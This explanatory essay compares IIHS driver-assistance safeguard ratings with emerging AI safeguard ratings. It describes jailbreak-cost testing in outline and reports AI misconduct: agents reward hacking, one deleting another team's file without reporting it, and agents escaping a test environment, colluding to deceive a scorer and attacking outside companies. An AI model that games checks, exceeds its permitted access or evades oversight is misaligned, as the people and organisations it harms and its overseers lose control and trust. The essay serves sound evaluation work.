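# What driver-assistance safeguard ratings suggest for independent ratings of AI safeguards

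## How driver-assistance safeguards are rated

A partial automation system steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while a human driver keeps supervising. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls this Level 2 driving automation. Examples include Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise. A driver-assistance safeguard is a feature of these systems that keeps the driver attentive or prevents misuse, such as a camera that tracks the driver's eyes or a lockout after the driver ignores a series of warnings.

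The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit funded by auto insurers, grades driver-assistance safeguards. It published its first grades in March 2024, in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. Similar scorecards now exist for AI developers and AI systems, some based on tests and others on what companies disclose. The car ratings are a good place to start because IIHS publishes its full method, including the specific materials used in its tests.

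### Why a car that steers itself needs a driver

A partially automated car combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed the driver selects and slows down behind slower traffic, with lane centering, which continuously adjusts the steering to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The combination cannot handle many routine road features and traffic situations, although it can look like self-driving on a clear highway. IIHS warns that drivers have to watch the road closely and be ready to take over.

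When IIHS (2022) announced the ratings program, Alexandra Mueller, the scientist in charge, explained that people find it harder to stay vigilant while waiting for a problem than while doing all the driving themselves. That applies even to drivers who understand the system's limits. Other drivers misuse the system on purpose, by watching videos or napping at highway speed. In a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot accelerated into a highway crash barrier. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a cellphone video game had most likely distracted the driver.

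A car can check a driver's gaze, head posture and hand position, but no device can tell whether the driver is concentrating on driving. Every test of driver monitoring therefore relies on proxies for attention.

IIHS has looked for evidence that partial automation prevents crashes and has not found any. Jessica Jermakian, its senior vice president of vehicle research, repeated in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* (June 2026) that the institute's data show no gain from adaptive cruise control and lane centering. If partial automation did prevent crashes, drivers might reasonably accept some lapses in attention. Driverless cars are a separate case because they have no human supervisor whose attention could lapse. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had police-reportable crashes at a rate 68% below that of human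 drivers in the same areas and years.

### Safeguards and competence

Safeguard ratings don't measure how well the car drives. IIHS excluded, for example, how reliably the cameras and radar identify obstacles, even though a failure there could also cause a crash. A car that steers poorly could therefore earn a good safeguard grade by keeping its driver alert.

Euro NCAP, the European body best known for its five-star crash ratings, combines how well a system assists with driving and how well it keeps the driver engaged into one grade. Under Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* (2026), a car can earn up to 100 points for Vehicle Assistance (how well it handles speed, traffic and steering) and up to 100 for Driver Engagement, and the lower of the two scores becomes its Assistance Competence score. Safety Backup, which covers blocked sensors, unresponsive drivers and collision avoidance, adds up to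 100 more. A total of 160 earns "very good", 140 "good", 120 "moderate" and 100 "entry". For example, a car with 90 points for assistance, 60 for engagement and 80 for backup has a competence score of 60, so it totals 140 and is graded "good". If its assistance score counted instead, it would total 170 and be graded "very good". Better assistance would not raise this car's total unless the carmaker also did more to keep the driver engaged. The engagement score also depends on what the company tells buyers. A system name containing "assist" earns 10 points, a neutral name earns 5, and a name containing "auto" or "pilot" earns none. Euro NCAP publishes the grade separately from the star rating, but a car with assisted driving must now score at least half marks on both driver monitoring and shared steering to earn any driver-monitoring points towards its stars.

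### What IIHS tests

IIHS rates only safeguards. Its engineers follow *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024). The protocol is still listed as Version I in IIHS's *Test protocols and technical information*, which has entries as recent as February 2026. The engineers drive on flat, straight roads in daylight and fair weather, at the posted limit or at 45 mph on a test track, and grade seven categories.

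Driver monitoring comes first, and many of its tests involve trying to defeat the monitoring. An engineer covers the driver-facing camera with black foil, once before the system is on and once while it is running. The driver drapes cheesecloth over a baseball cap so that the camera cannot see the driver's face. The driver then looks down at the center of the steering wheel, first moving only the eyes and then the whole head. To test hand monitoring, the driver holds up a foam block about the size of a smartphone. On cars that sense hands through the wheel, the driver repeats this test with an ankle weight of up to five pounds strapped to the wheel to imitate the driver's hands.

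IIHS gives a good grade to a system that detects wandering eyes, a lowered head and occupied hands, and issues an alert within 15 seconds in each case. Detecting two of the three earns an acceptable grade, detecting one earns marginal, and detecting none earns poor. A system gets credit for tracking the driver's eyes or head only if it also passes both covered-camera tests and at least one of the two covered-face tests.

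A single test is used to grade two more categories, attention reminders and emergency procedures. The driver looks down, picks up the foam block and ignores the car for up to 35 seconds. For a good grade on reminders, the car must issue two kinds of alert at the same time, such as a chime and a visual warning, within 10 seconds. It must then add a third kind, such as a tug on the seat belt, or begin to slow down, within 20 seconds. The limits for an acceptable grade are 15 and 30 seconds. A car that meets the 15-second limit but not the 30-second one is graded marginal, and a car that misses the 15-second limit is graded poor.

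The emergency grade depends on how many of three countermeasures the system has: beginning to slow the car within 35 seconds, sending an SOS to a help center or the emergency services, and locking the driver out of the automation until the next time the car starts. The lockout may begin only after the driver has resumed control, because nobody would be steering if the automation shut off while the driver was unresponsive.

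Three smaller categories concern the driver's part in decisions:

- Automated lane changes must wait for the driver to start or confirm them. IIHS gives only good or poor here.
- After a stop in traffic, cruise control should not set off again if the driver is looking elsewhere or if the car has stood for two minutes.
- Lane centering should stay on when the driver nudges the car to one side of the lane, as one would to avoid a pothole. A system that switches off at every touch of the wheel discourages people from steering at all.

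The last category, safety features, covers protections whose value IIHS regards as proven: seat belts, automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention. Engineers try to start the automation with each one off, then try to unbuckle or switch off each one while the automation is running, for a total of six tests. A system that passes all six is rated good, five acceptable, four marginal, and fewer than four poor.

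Engineers run each test except the lane-change check three times and grade the worst run. Between most runs, the driver gets out, locks the car, unlocks it and restarts it. A system that warns the driver in two runs but not in the third fails, although averaging the runs would give it a better score.

A car gets a poor overall grade, whatever else it does, if its system does not monitor the driver or issues no alerts in response to the driver's behavior.

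The IIHS grade is mostly a test-based rating, meaning one based on how the product behaves when the rater tries it under set conditions. A few parts depend on the manufacturer's word, even though the rater can buy the car and test it on a track. Engineers rely on the owner's manual or the company to find out whether the car makes lane changes the driver didn't ask for. They also ask the company whether and how the car sends an SOS and locks the driver out. For systems that work only on mapped stretches of highway, the company must verify several other results. These parts resemble a disclosure-based rating, which is based on what a company publishes, promises or answers in a survey.

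### From category grades to one grade

Each category grade carries a number of demerits, or penalty points. IIHS adds them up and reads the overall grade off the total.

| Category | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety features | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Driver monitoring, attention reminders and emergency procedures (each) | 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Cooperative steering | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
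| Cruise control auto-resume | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Automated lane change | 0 | n/a | n/a | 5 |
| **Total for the overall grade** | **0–9** | **10–29** | **30–49** | **above 49** |

Suppose a system is rated acceptable on driver monitoring (5 demerits) and emergency procedures (5), marginal on auto-resume (3) and good on everything else. Its total of 13 makes it acceptable overall. If the same system failed three or more of the six safety-feature tests, so that it would run with the seat belt undone or emergency braking off, its safety-features rating would drop to poor, adding 50 demerits. Its total would then be 63 and its overall rating poor, even though it would still monitor and warn the driver as well as before.

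The weights show what IIHS thinks matters most. Safety features is the only category where a poor grade by itself makes a system poor overall, and even an acceptable grade there, which adds 10 demerits, rules out an overall good. One poor grade on monitoring, reminders or emergency procedures limits a system to marginal, and two make it poor. The three smaller categories count for much less. A system could be poor on all three because it changes lanes unasked, drives off while the driver is looking down and switches off when the driver touches the wheel. With good grades elsewhere, it would have 20 demerits and still be rated acceptable overall.

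### The first results

IIHS tested 14 systems from nine carmakers and rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* lists the grades by category as follows.

| Category | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Attention reminders | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Emergency procedures | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Automated lane change | 12 | n/a | n/a | 2 |
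| Cruise control auto-resume | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Cooperative steering | 11 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Safety features | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

The system rated acceptable was Teammate, an option on the Lexus LS. Its grades add up to 21 demerits, 15 of them for marginal driver monitoring. Its reminders were quick. When the driver looked down while holding the block, it gave audible and visual alerts after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. Super Cruise had the only complete set of emergency procedures but poor driver monitoring, and it was rated marginal, with 46 demerits.

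Nissan's Ariya offered two systems. The hands-on version received 45 demerits and was rated marginal. The hands-free version received 50, one too many for a marginal rating, and was rated poor. It passed every safety-feature test, which the hands-on version did not, but it was worse at monitoring the driver. The hands-free version has the lower safeguard rating, but buyers might well think it the better product, and it is perhaps the better driving technology.

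Ford's BlueCruise was rated poor largely because of one category, safety features, which accounted for 50 of its 73 demerits. It tied for the best driver monitoring of the 14 systems and had good attention reminders. With a good grade for safety features, it would have had 23 demerits, about the same as the Lexus.

IIHS drew a hopeful conclusion from these poor results. Its president, David Harkey, noted that no system did well across the board but that at least one did well in each category, and inferred that "the fixes are readily available". Harkey added that some of them might need only a software update. If a car already on sale performs a function, the function is technically possible and some company has found it worth building, so other companies cannot claim that IIHS is asking for the impossible. A car that matched the best grade in every category would have 5 demerits and rate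 good overall, although no real car came close to that.

Harkey's claim needs a small correction for driver monitoring, where no system earned a good grade. The two Ford systems came closest. They reacted at once to a covered lens or face but failed to notice that the driver's hands were full. The claim about software also has limits. Keeping the automation off until the driver buckles up looks like a software change, but the Mercedes-Benz in the test had no driver-monitoring camera, and an update can't add one. No company had yet combined all the safeguards in one car, either. Harkey's argument is still a strong reply to an industry that might call the standard unreasonable, and IIHS (2026) used it again in October when cargo vans and work pickups did badly in crash-avoidance tests.

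### AI safeguards and the proposal to copy IIHS

An AI safeguard is a measure that keeps an AI system from causing or assisting harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor use for signs of abuse, and limit who can reach the most capable systems. Some of these measures roughly correspond to safeguards in cars. A refusal is like automation that will not start for an unbelted driver, and an account suspension is like a lockout for the rest of the drive. An engineer who puts foil over a camera is doing much the same job as a tester who rewords a forbidden request to get it past a filter. As with cars, safeguards are distinct from competence, so the measures that stop someone from using a model to write malware are separate from how well the model writes code.

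The comparison between driver-assistance and AI safeguards is imperfect in at least one respect. A car's safeguards protect the driver as well as other people, and most drivers want to arrive safely. An AI safeguard may have to stop a user who keeps trying to harm others, or an AI system that is itself misbehaving.

In *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2023) proposed an AI institution modeled on IIHS. He argued that AI companies know far more about their models than regulators do, and that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without useful detail on its architecture, training data or computing power. Car safety once had a similar information gap. Academic crash researchers began to close it by testing specific parts and showing carmakers the results, and companies soon fitted safer door latches with no law requiring them to. Insurers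 founded IIHS in 1959 to do the same on a larger scale. Frazier's consortium would measure what AI models can do and track their effects on society, and he drew three lessons from IIHS for building it.

IIHS has changed its frontal crash tests as carmakers learned to pass the old ones, as new features appeared, and as those features created unexpected dangers. An organization rating AI safeguards would have to revise its tests at least as readily. IIHS also reports results in a form that ordinary buyers can use.

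Frazier also expected that a new ratings body would have serious difficulty hiring experts. Testers have to anticipate a technology's unintended consequences, which he thought takes as much skill as building it, and people with that skill can earn large salaries at AI companies and work there with the best equipment. The Federal Reserve attracts leading economists partly through prestige, but a new body has none yet, so Frazier thought it might have to start by paying well.

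Frazier's last lesson concerns public trust, which he calls a social license. In the mid-1990s, news stories about injuries from seat belts led carmakers and regulators to consider retreating from them, and IIHS helped change public opinion. Frazier argues that people listened because the institute did not depend on carmakers for money and had publicly contradicted them for decades. When companies advertised their 1972 models as safer, IIHS ran the same tests on old and new cars and found that the new ones cost more to repair. A rater of AI could need similar public trust once people have grown used to a product and find its precautions a nuisance.

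In a companion essay in The Regulatory Review, *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions*, Frazier extended the idea to quantum computing and geoengineering. He argued that because American courts, presidents and Congress had all tightened their control over federal agencies, an independent tester could start work sooner than a new agency and pursue more ambitious goals.

Frazier conceded that cars are easier to rate than AI. Crashes are immediate and visible, and the public understands what causes them. Harms from AI may build up over years, and even specialists may not know how severe they will be or how long they will last. For the harms that worry Frazier most, AI raters would often lack the kind of large crash record that car raters can check their tests against.

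Frazier's examples are crash tests, bumpers and seat belts. He could hardly have discussed IIHS's safeguard grades, because he wrote six months before the first ones were released. The benchmark he offers as a starting point, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, measures progress towards human-level AI, so it tests competence rather than safeguards. The 2024 IIHS protocol is a closer precedent for rating AI safeguards, because IIHS engineers try to defeat a protection and record whether it holds.

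## The case for grading what an AI system does under test

A test-based rating of AI safeguards works much like the IIHS tests. The rater asks an AI model for help with something harmful, tries to get around its safeguards, or gives it a task it could cheat on, and records what the model does. The best argument for this approach is that every product faces the same conditions, so people can compare the results.

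Comparing the safety of AI models is close to impossible without common tests. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues pointed out in *HELM Safety* (2024) that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, since 2018, but evaluations of the leading models had used only 12 of them by March 2024. Developers who reported results generally did so only for a few benchmarks they had chosen themselves. Outside testers did not always make comparison easier, as when the UK's AI Safety Institute published results for five models without naming them. Kaiyom and colleagues responded by running the same five benchmarks on 24 named models.

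FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made a similar complaint in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which launched its ranking of AI safeguards. AI companies usually compare a model's safeguards with those of the version before it. That shows whether the company has improved, but it doesn't help a customer choose between two companies.

Good intentions also don't improve a test result. A company can sincerely promise that its model will not help anyone make a chemical weapon while its filters miss requests that a determined user would think of. Similarly, telling drivers in the owner's manual to watch the road doesn't raise the grade of a car that fails to detect when they look down.

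Anyone who doubts a test result can also repeat the test, although AI raters can offer this only in part. IIHS can describe its foam block and ankle weight to everyone because the information is hardly dangerous. FAR.AI withholds the details of successful attacks from the public but gives them on request to government bodies, AI developers and established security researchers. Gray Swan publishes the results of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how models behave on safety tests, but keeps the test questions private to keep them out of training data. Most readers of these AI ratings therefore have to trust some of the method or rely on a specialist who has seen it.

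### What it costs to defeat a safeguard

A jailbreak is any technique that gets past a model's safeguards. FAR.AI measures how much an attacker would have to spend to find one that works reliably. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the ranking, covers the flagship models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers tested each model through the interface its developer offers to programmers, Gemini in the week of June 29, 2026, and the other three in the week of July 13.

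The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were for technical information that is dangerous whatever the user's stated purpose, and in the other half the user's bad intentions were obvious. Language models drafted the requests, and outside specialists reviewed the technical half.

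Timm and colleagues then collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced tester chose the other 500. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the 72 requests in an area. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each attack on eight requests per area and dropped it from any area where it failed on more than half. The remaining attacks had to work on half of 24 new requests before the team ran them on all 72.

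| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Random search found a universal jailbreak about once in 16 tries against Grok 4.5 and once in 56 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's attacks succeeded far more often, and 77% were universal jailbreaks against Grok. But both sets of attacks mostly exploited the same weaknesses. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five areas, their success rates fell in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93). Random search therefore seems a fair guide to where a model is weak.

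The dollar figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. Unlike the other two figures, the $14,000 is an estimated minimum. A thousand failed attacks cannot prove that no successful one exists, so Timm and colleagues estimated the least an attacker would probably have to spend to find one if it does exist.

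Software also graded the answers, counting one as a success for the attacker only if it scored high enough on how fully it complied, how relevant it was and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. When people graded 600 answers by hand, they agreed with the software on 89%. The software wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones, so the table probably understates the number of jailbreaks. But nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate. A universal jailbreak shows that the safeguards failed, which is what the rating measures, but not that the attacker would have ended up with a working weapon.

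Timm and colleagues first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting, but ran Gemini and Grok at their highest. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference put the two models that resisted the attacks at a disadvantage. Until recently, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, doubted that developers could build effective defenses against this kind of misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* It is somewhat reassuring that an organization whose leader had those doubts found no way past the two models' safeguards.

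The results for two versions of Grok support FAR.AI's complaint about companies that compare a model only with its predecessor. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, so SpaceXAI could truthfully have announced a large improvement. But in the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was either about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more vulnerable, and it had the weakest safeguards of the four flagship models.

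### Defenses that competitors already run

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the ranking. To meet it, a model needs reasonable, up-to-date safeguards against a defined family of common jailbreaks, good enough that no known or easily found jailbreak in that family reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI based the standard on existing industry practice. Every weakness it found has a known defense that some developer has described publicly and uses in a publicly available product.

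Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defense, so that one can catch what another misses. Filters can check the model's inputs and outputs. Monitors can check the model's reasoning before it answers, or track its internal activity for signs that it is about to produce something dangerous. Developers can also train the model to put their instructions above the user's, so that a user cannot simply tell it to drop its rules.

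David Harkey argued similarly from the 2024 IIHS results that the fixes were available, since at least one car did well in nearly every category. But no car combined all the best safeguards, so someone could still doubt that they would work together in one product. FAR.AI's evidence is stronger on this point, because Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in all five areas, as did the two companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

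However, catching up may take an AI company longer than a software update would take a carmaker. The most robust safeguards in FAR.AI's test followed more than a year of work on layered defenses. Anthropic deployed such defenses with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so with ChatGPT Agent that July. A carmaker can also buy a rival's car and take it apart, but an AI company has to rely on what a rival chooses to publish about its filters, because they run on the rival's servers.

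A minimum standard matters more for AI than for cars. If Lexus improves its driver monitoring, people in and around Lexus cars are safer even if every other carmaker does nothing. But an attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok. FAR.AI concludes that everyone's safety depends heavily on the weakest model an attacker can reach, although some attackers will give up or attract attention while they search. By the same reasoning, its ranking has a large gap, because it covers only models that run on their developers' servers. An attacker can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has released its internal parameters, and run it without filters.

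FAR.AI does not treat meeting the standard as certifying that a model is secure. It did not test attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be particularly effective against the best-defended models but cost much more to run. A failure is more informative than a pass, because it means a model is vulnerable to attacks that competitors already stop.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused every request would be useless, but it would have no universal jailbreaks, so it would tie for first place on FAR.AI's leaderboard, which counts only successful attacks. The real danger is that a company seeking a better grade could make its model refuse anything that mentions toxins or malware, depriving nurses and network administrators of a useful tool. *Fortress*, a Scale Labs benchmark about national security risks, measures both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals because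 safeguards against misuse sometimes block useful information.

Cars have a similar problem, but buyers can notice it more easily. A car that chimed constantly would pass most tests of whether it alerts the driver, but few people would buy it after a test drive. A customer trying out a chatbot is less likely to discover which harmless questions it refuses, because most of them won't come up during the trial.

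Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that scores both errors, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The company, which compares AI models for businesses, released the index on December 1 with a list of 56 models. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether models still refuse under common attacks. It includes harmful and harmless requests for each type of harm, so a model cannot do well by refusing a whole subject. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on refusals because the harms are so serious.

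Suppose refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores 100 on harmful requests, 0 on harmless ones and 67 overall. A model that refuses 90% of the harmful requests and answers 95% of the harmless ones scores about 92. If only refusals of harmful requests counted, the model that refuses everything would win by 100 to 90. The choice of weights matters, because a rating that put nearly all the weight on refusals would have the same problem as FAR.AI's leaderboard.

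Artificial Analysis deliberately started with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, in areas including offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety and mass-casualty weapons. It left out bias, manipulation and political leaning, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. This choice makes the grades harder to dispute, but it also excludes many requests where people would disagree about whether a model was being careful or obstructive. Even weapons questions can be hard to classify. The specialists who reviewed FAR.AI's technical requests disagreed more about chemistry and explosives than about other areas, because the same procedures can have educational or industrial uses.

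The index also shows that equal conditions can mean different things. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, including any filters the developers have added, and runs open-weight models on its own machines without separate filters. A motivated attacker would do the same, though a developer of open models might call this unfair. The company keeps the attacker's situation constant and lets the safeguards differ, which seems right for a rating of misuse.

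### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Some AI safeguards have to restrain the system itself, with no attacker involved. One of the 17 benchmarks tracked by Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that satisfies a task's scoring without doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

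Gray Swan runs each of 20 models through 25 scenarios and repeats every variant five times. The score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. The seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and the four open-weight models from 16.6% to 44.1%. The two models that cheated most, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%, were closed, so being closed did not guarantee good behavior.

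With only 25 scenarios, the uncertainty is large. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, and its upper end is just below the best Gemini 4 score. Differences of a few points between models may therefore mean little, but the gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too wide to be due to chance.

The order changes from test to test. Google's newest models were among the strongest against outsiders who try to hijack an agent while it works for someone else. On misuse, Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt to get help with a chemical or biological weapon will succeed:

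| Model | Chemical | Biological | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

These numbers are not directly comparable with FAR.AI's finding that an earlier OpenAI model had no universal jailbreaks, though they may look worse for OpenAI. FAR.AI counts an attack only if it works on most requests in an area, while Gray Swan counts every success. A low success rate per attempt can still matter if an attacker keeps trying. If attempts were independent, a 2.9% chance of success on each would give about a 77% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, but Faisal reports that Gray Swan found these safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

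### Testing the product that a teenager uses

FAR.AI tests models through an interface for programmers, which few teenagers use. A chatbot app may have its own filters, age checks and default settings, so a grade for the underlying model may not apply to the app. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the family media nonprofit Common Sense Media, bases its approach on crash-test ratings and tests whole products.

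Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes tests in which researchers pose as teenagers, some curious, some vulnerable and some provocative. Where they can, they use accounts set up for minors, with the product's age protections switched on. They hold short and long conversations and often repeat the same prompt, because a model may answer it differently each time.

The institute judges the product against eight principles, such as keeping children safe and supporting human connection, and gives each principle one of five risk levels from minimal to unacceptable. It applies stricter standards to what it calls Red Lines, which currently cover suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, disordered eating, and reinforcing delusional beliefs. For example, a product must currently detect at least 95% of clear statements that a young person is in crisis.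 If 10,000 teenagers made such a statement, a product that just met this demanding threshold could miss 500 of them, so the institute also takes the number of users into account.

Researchers base the overall rating on how serious and how likely each harm is, not on an average. A severe harm counts as high risk even if it is unlikely, and as unacceptable if it is any more likely than that, however well the product does elsewhere. A negligible harm never rates above low risk. The IIHS demerits for safety features have a similar effect.

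The institute's ratings give up some of the advantages of a pure test. The institute says they reflect the judgment of researchers and advisers rather than a formula, so another team could see the same conversations and give a different rating. It asks companies for information before testing, though it proceeds even if they don't reply. Some of its questions, such as what a company does with children's data, can't be answered by talking to a chatbot. It also accepts funding from some of the companies whose products it rates. In return, it can catch problems that FAR.AI's method would miss, such as a chatbot that answers every question safely but encourages a lonely teenager to depend on it.

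### What outsiders cannot test

Critics of test-based ratings can object that outside testers try only released products and look only for harms the testers have thought of. The first limit matters little for cars. A prototype on a manufacturer's test track rarely hurts anyone elsewhere, so IIHS can wait to test a car until it is on sale.

AI systems have caused harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. A rater that assessed only products on sale that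 month could have given them all top grades without learning about these agents.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. It cannot publish everything relevant, because some of the information would help attackers or competitors. It has begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's.

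Testers can fairly reply that the released product is the right thing to test for misuse, because most people who want to misuse AI can reach nothing else. The objection also rests on a stronger claim than the testers make. FAR.AI describes its ranking as a floor, and a model that fails a test of known harms has a real problem even if others remain undiscovered.

Raters can also use public contests to search more widely than any fixed list of attacks allows. Gray Swan runs such contests and has paid more than $1 million in prizes to people who break models' safeguards. In its latest contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models from November 16 to 27, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Contests are probably better at finding new ways to cause a known harm than at finding a harm that nobody has considered, because the organizers have to decide what counts as a break. FAR.AI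 and the Youth AI Safety Institute both plan to update their tests as they learn more, as IIHS has done with its crash tests.

Tests of released models could also provide indirect evidence about unreleased ones. Research Anthropic published in August found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. If so, the reward-hacking scores may be evidence of how a company trains its models in general, but they are weak evidence about any particular unreleased model because behavior can change a lot between versions. For example, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, more than three times the rate of Claude Opus 5.5.

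## The case for grading what AI companies disclose and promise

Tests of released products could not have caught the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, but a rating based on what companies disclose can cover the period before release. Raters can ask whether a developer checks a new model for dangerous behavior before its own staff start using it widely, and lower the grade if it doesn't.

Some risks also depend on who can stop a launch. Suppose a company's safety team concludes that a model is too dangerous to release, and the chief executive disagrees. The safety team might make the final decision at one company and the chief executive at another. Both companies' models could behave identically, so evaluators couldn't discover this difference by testing them.

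The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found weaknesses in what companies disclose about outside testing and in who can stop a deployment. Of the nine companies graded, only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing fits with internal use, and it admitted that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

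Using evidence that ended on June 3, before the Hugging Face attack, the reviewers recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before broad internal use began. They hardly predicted the attack, since the agents involved were taking a test rather than doing everyday work, but they were examining a stage of development that no test of a public product covers.

### How the AI Safety Index works

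The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The Summer 2026 edition of its index is the fourth, and it uses 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment covers how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders check the results.
- Current harms covers safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
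- Safety frameworks are the policies in which companies describe how they will identify and manage severe risks.
- Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing covers what a company tells governments and the public, and how it lobbies on safety laws.

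The institute's staff collected company documents, research papers, news reports and benchmark results. They also sent each company a 35-question survey asking for information that companies rarely publish, such as their financial ties to outside evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, against a fixed standard rather than on a curve. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get an overall score. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0. The institute uses the older name xAI for SpaceXAI.

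| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
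| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

All nine companies passed information sharing, but six failed existential safety. The other three passed mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Reviewers found that even these three had no explicit strategy for controlling very advanced AI.

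The institute's text and tables disagree in two places. In the text, the highest grade for existential safety is C-, but it is D+ in every table, including the one for that domain in the full report. OpenAI's overall grade is C+ in the text but C in the table. The table seems to be right here too, because its grades require a minimum score, which is 2.3 for a C+. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in the institute's previous *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 2.28, which lowered its grade from C+ to C.

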